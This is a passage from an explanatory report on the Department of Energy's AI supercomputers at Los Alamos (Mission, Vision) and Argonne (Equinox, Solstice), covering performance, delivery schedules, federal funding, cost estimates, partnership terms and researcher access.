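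Los Alamos expects each Rubin GPU to deliver over 12 times the AI performance of a Hopper GPU in Venado. That is close to the ratio between NVIDIA's ratings for Rubin at 4 bits (50 petaflops) and Hopper at 8 bits (4 petaflops). With both chips at 8 bits, the gain is just under nine times, so only models that tolerate 4-bit numbers would get the full benefit.

None of these tests used the complete machines. A test on one chip leaves out the network, the shared storage and the time that thousands of processors spend waiting for each other, all of which affect a large simulation. Los Alamos plans similar tests of the Rubin GPU, followed by small trial systems, before the main delivery.

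### How the dates have moved

Los Alamos invited bids for Mission on 3 September 2024. At the time, it planned to receive the machine in late 2026 or early 2027 and to accept it, after testing, in August or September 2027. When it announced the winners in October 2025, it still expected both Mission and Vision to be operating in 2027.

The June 2026 newsletter has a later schedule. Small early-access and test systems are due between January and March 2027, followed in August by a system for checking that the weapons codes still give correct answers. Ranger and Sandstone are due in September 2027, about when the laboratory had once hoped to accept the finished machine. Classified production work is scheduled to begin in March 2028. The main delivery has therefore slipped by six months to a year.

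Also in June, NVIDIA still expected both machines to be operational in 2027. That could be true of Mission if "operational" includes test runs before the move to classified work. In July, NNSA and Los Alamos said the two machines would be fully deployed in "2027 and 2028", but didn't say which dates applied to Vision or why the schedule had changed.

The first Vera server was due at Los Alamos in the summer of 2026, for a test bed. The laboratory's website has since carried the undated headline "NVIDIA CPU arrives at Los Alamos", so the server did arrive. Starlight, the first part of Mission itself, was due in November, but Los Alamos does not appear to have announced its delivery by early December. That is only weak evidence of a delay, since the laboratory could have received two racks for a classified machine without publicising it.

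## Who pays for the machines, and who gets to use them?

The federal government pays for Mission and Vision, and Los Alamos and its sister laboratories control who uses them. At Argonne, DOE and its corporate partners will share the cost and computing time of Equinox and Solstice, but DOE did not disclose either side's share when it announced the deal. The administration has asked Congress for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, but Congress had not granted the money by early December 2026.

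### Public money at Los Alamos

HPE is the prime contractor for Mission and Vision, responsible for delivering both machines, while NVIDIA supplies parts of them. This is close to how DOE usually buys a supercomputer. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its choice of companies, it expected to pay from future budgets, "contingent upon the availability of appropriations". Congress could therefore still delay or shrink the project by withholding money.

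The partners have given two funding figures for Mission and Vision, but neither is the price of the machines. NNSA linked the two machines to $115 million from the budget act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. It said the money was for speeding up its national security work through AI, which could include software, staff and other computers. The same act gave NNSA a total of $3.885 billion, available until the end of fiscal 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). HPE called Mission and Vision "part of" a $370 million DOE investment in science, AI and national security. It did not list the other parts, so $370 million is best read as an upper limit for the pair.

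The figures are compatible because $115 million is a source of funds and $370 million is a total commitment. If NNSA spent the whole $115 million on the two machines, and HPE's total includes it, up to $255 million would have to come from other budgets. Nobody has published a breakdown to confirm this.

NNSA should not find it hard to fund the full $370 million, which is less than 2% of one year's money for its weapons account, the source of funding for its simulation programme. The account received $20.4 billion in fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed raising it to $22.1 billion for 2027, which is $5.4 billion less than the administration wanted.

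### The terms at Argonne

The Department of Energy did not explain how the "shared investments and shared computing power" at Argonne would work. NVIDIA said that Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that companies will help pay for it and run their own work on it. The table compares the terms at the two laboratories. "Not stated" means that the term is not in DOE's October 2025 announcement.

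| Term | Mission and Vision | Equinox and Solstice |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Federal appropriations | DOE and companies; shares not stated |
| Price | No more than $370 million for both, on HPE's figure | Not stated |
| Owner of the hardware | Presumably the government | Not stated |
| Site | Los Alamos | Argonne |
| Who pays for power and buildings | Presumably NNSA | Not stated |
| Operator | Los Alamos | Not stated |
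| Computing time | Government laboratories | Shared with industry; split not stated |
| Competition | Los Alamos invited bids for Mission in 2024 | Not stated |

The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, a budget document for the programme that funds the ALCF, describes the programme's computing centres as helping to "deploy and manage Genesis Mission computing resources". The ALCF is therefore the likely operator, at least in part.

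Ownership is less clear. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, described the Argonne collaboration as "tapping into the power of OCI", the company's cloud service. Oracle also sells a version of that service in which it installs and runs its own hardware in a customer's building. If Equinox works this way, Oracle could own the machine, with DOE housing it at Argonne rather than buying it.

Lux at Oak Ridge is the only concrete example of how computing time is divided, with half going to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users. The same split on Solstice would give DOE's researchers the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs, five times as many as Equinox has, but the announcement doesn't commit Argonne to it.

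### Oracle's interim cloud access

Oracle offered interim access to cloud GPUs to scientists "from Argonne and across the country". They could begin training models and adapting their software before Equinox arrived, then move to Equinox, which has similar chips.

DOE did not give the number of GPUs, the length of the arrangement or the price. It also did not say whether Oracle was donating the time, selling it or counting it towards its share of the investment. These details matter more now that Equinox is late and researchers have to rely on the interim service for longer. A few hundred GPUs would be enough to prepare software, but not for the large training runs that DOE wants Equinox to handle.

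### What Solstice might cost

A rough cost estimate shows why DOE wanted partners. Industry estimates commonly put the price of a Grace Blackwell rack at about $3 million. At that price, Equinox's 139 racks would cost about $420 million, and the 1,389 racks of the original Solstice about $4.2 billion. Large customers may pay less, but storage, the wider network and a new building would add to the total. The Rubin version of Solstice will probably cost more.

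Electricity is also a large expense, so it matters a great deal which side pays for it. If the Rubin version of Solstice draws 320 to 380 megawatts all year, its electricity will cost about $195 million to $235 million a year at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 40 to 48% of the entire $490 million DOE requested for 2027 for its leadership computing facilities at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which run Aurora and Frontier.

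### The $1.2 billion request

In April 2026, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees the Genesis Mission. The request was for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The office had received no appropriation for fiscal 2026.

Two Department of Energy (DOE) documents differ on what the money is for. *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the office's formal case to Congress, lists buying supercomputers, running them and improving the laboratories' infrastructure. *Budget in Brief* (2026) mentions operations, infrastructure and some quantum work, but not buying the machines. The request is almost two and a half times the $490 million requested for the leadership computing facilities, which suggests that it covers more than running costs. If it includes hardware, taxpayers would be buying some of the equipment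 in a partnership that DOE has promoted partly for its private investment.

The number of machines is also in dispute. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, counted three: Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The White House counted seven at Argonne and Oak Ridge in the *Department of Energy* chapter of its budget. DOE wrote only "multiple", but its footnotes point to Argonne's announcement, which covered five machines, and to an Oak Ridge announcement covering two. Seven is therefore the better reading:

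- Equinox, Solstice, Tara, Minerva and Janus at Argonne;
- Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge.

NVIDIA counted a different seven in October 2025, including Mission and Vision. Zhang may have omitted Discovery because the Office of Science already funds it as a separate project, OLCF-6. Whichever count is right, DOE has not divided the $1.2 billion among the machines. It lists the whole amount under Washington headquarters in its table of spending by site, so there is no separate federal figure for Equinox or Solstice.

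DOE's budget documents confirm that the administration wants to redirect money from the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 that DOE has not yet committed to projects. Zhang traced the money to a programme for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks for producing and using hydrogen fuel. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) instead describes the $1.2 billion as a transfer from the Office of Science. That is probably a mistake, because DOE's own footnote identifies the infrastructure act as the source, although the administration did propose cutting the Office of Science by a similar amount, $1.1 billion.

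### What Congress has done

The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, *H.R. 9022* (2026). The Congressional Research Service and the House Science Committee both confirm that the bill went to the full House on 22 May without money for the new office. The committee also omitted a separate $3.5 billion transfer from the infrastructure act for power stations, so its decision may have had more to do with the source of the money than with supercomputers.

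The House Appropriations Committee did support AI computing through the existing Office of Science. It proposed $8.525 billion for that office, compared with the administration's $7.139 billion, and promised more for high-performance computing and the Genesis Mission. The computing programme would get about $1.18 billion, $59 million more than in 2026. The increase could help Argonne, but it is only about 5% of the $1.2 billion request.

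The Senate moved more slowly. Its appropriators were still stuck on their full-year bills in July, according to *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill on 12 November. The two chambers still have to agree on a final version.

The government is funded by a stopgap act that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such acts normally continue the previous year's funding and rarely pay for new programmes. The AI and quantum office had no appropriation in 2026, so it probably cannot spend any of the $1.2 billion yet.

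This need not have stopped work on Equinox. DOE planned to receive the machine in 2026, when little or none of the 2027 money could have arrived, so the companies or existing DOE budgets must have covered the early costs. Solstice is at greater risk. If DOE was counting on the requested money to prepare the site and the request is refused, it would have to find the money elsewhere, ask the companies for more or build a smaller machine.

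### Is the partnership a good deal?

DOE's main argument is speed. A normal purchase can take years. Los Alamos invited bids for Mission in September 2024 and expects most of the machine three years later. Lux went live less than 13 months after its announcement, though it missed its target. Equinox would take about 14 months if it arrived at the end of 2026.

The comparison overstates how much time the partnership saves, though. DOE had been negotiating with the companies before it announced either machine, while the three years for Mission include the time DOE spent choosing a supplier. Mission also can't be finished until new chips are available, and it needs a design suited to weapons codes. Equinox uses a product that NVIDIA already sells in large numbers, which DOE could have bought quickly with its own money if Congress had provided enough.

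That makes shared cost the stronger argument. The racks alone for the original Solstice would have cost roughly $4.2 billion, almost four times the 2026 budget of DOE's whole computing research programme. Without private money, DOE's researchers would probably get a much smaller machine.

Whether the public gets a fair return depends on terms that DOE has not disclosed. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) reported the day after the launch that DOE had given no cost and had not answered a request for comment. A supercomputing specialist who reviewed the plans also could not tell who was paying for Solstice. DOE could reply that companies need to negotiate in confidence, and that Oak Ridge has since published rules and minimum purchases for Lux. But the administration has already asked Congress for $1.2 billion, and lawmakers can't judge the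 request properly without knowing what the companies will contribute and receive.

Letting companies use a public site for commercial work also needs a justification. Argonne can offer land, experienced staff and possibly a large power supply, all valuable to a cloud company. The argument for the arrangement is that the companies bring hardware the laboratory could not otherwise afford. If they bought all the racks for the original Solstice and DOE paid only for its 200 megawatts of electricity, DOE would spend about $610 million over five years at the same assumed price, or 13% of the combined cost of racks and power. Half the computing time would then be a bargain for the public, even if DOE also paid for a fairly expensive building. If DOE bought most of the racks as well, half the time would be a poor return.

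Dependence on NVIDIA is a further risk. All four machines use its GPUs, and DOE expects researchers at Argonne to use NVIDIA software to train and run their models. Some of that software works only on NVIDIA chips, so switching suppliers later could mean rewriting and retesting programs. This would weaken Argonne's position when it negotiates for its next machine.

DOE as a whole depends less on NVIDIA than Argonne's new machines suggest. Lux and Discovery use AMD chips, and Aurora uses Intel GPUs. Many AI researchers already know NVIDIA's software, which should help them start work on Equinox sooner. The risk of depending on NVIDIA is greatest for research groups that build everything around Solstice and have no time or money to maintain a second version of their programs.

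### How researchers will get time

DOE has promised scientists across the country access to Equinox and Solstice, and Argonne is working with Oracle and NVIDIA to prepare "thousands of researchers" to use them. The October announcement did not include an application procedure, eligibility rules or prices for companies.

Argonne could extend to Equinox and Solstice the process it already uses for Aurora, where scientists compete for time by submitting proposals that reviewers judge on merit. One route is INCITE, a DOE programme for projects that need very large amounts of computing. Argonne could combine this competition with a split like the one on Lux, but university groups without Genesis funding would then want to know how much time remained for open competition.

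Mission will have no open call because its work is classified. Vision's projects will include those in Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a program through which Los Alamos funds its own scientists' ideas. An outside researcher would probably need to join one of those projects as a collaborator. Both machines can serve several groups at once while keeping their work separate.

For a scientist outside the laboratories who needs a large DOE computer now, the established route at Argonne is still a proposal for Aurora.
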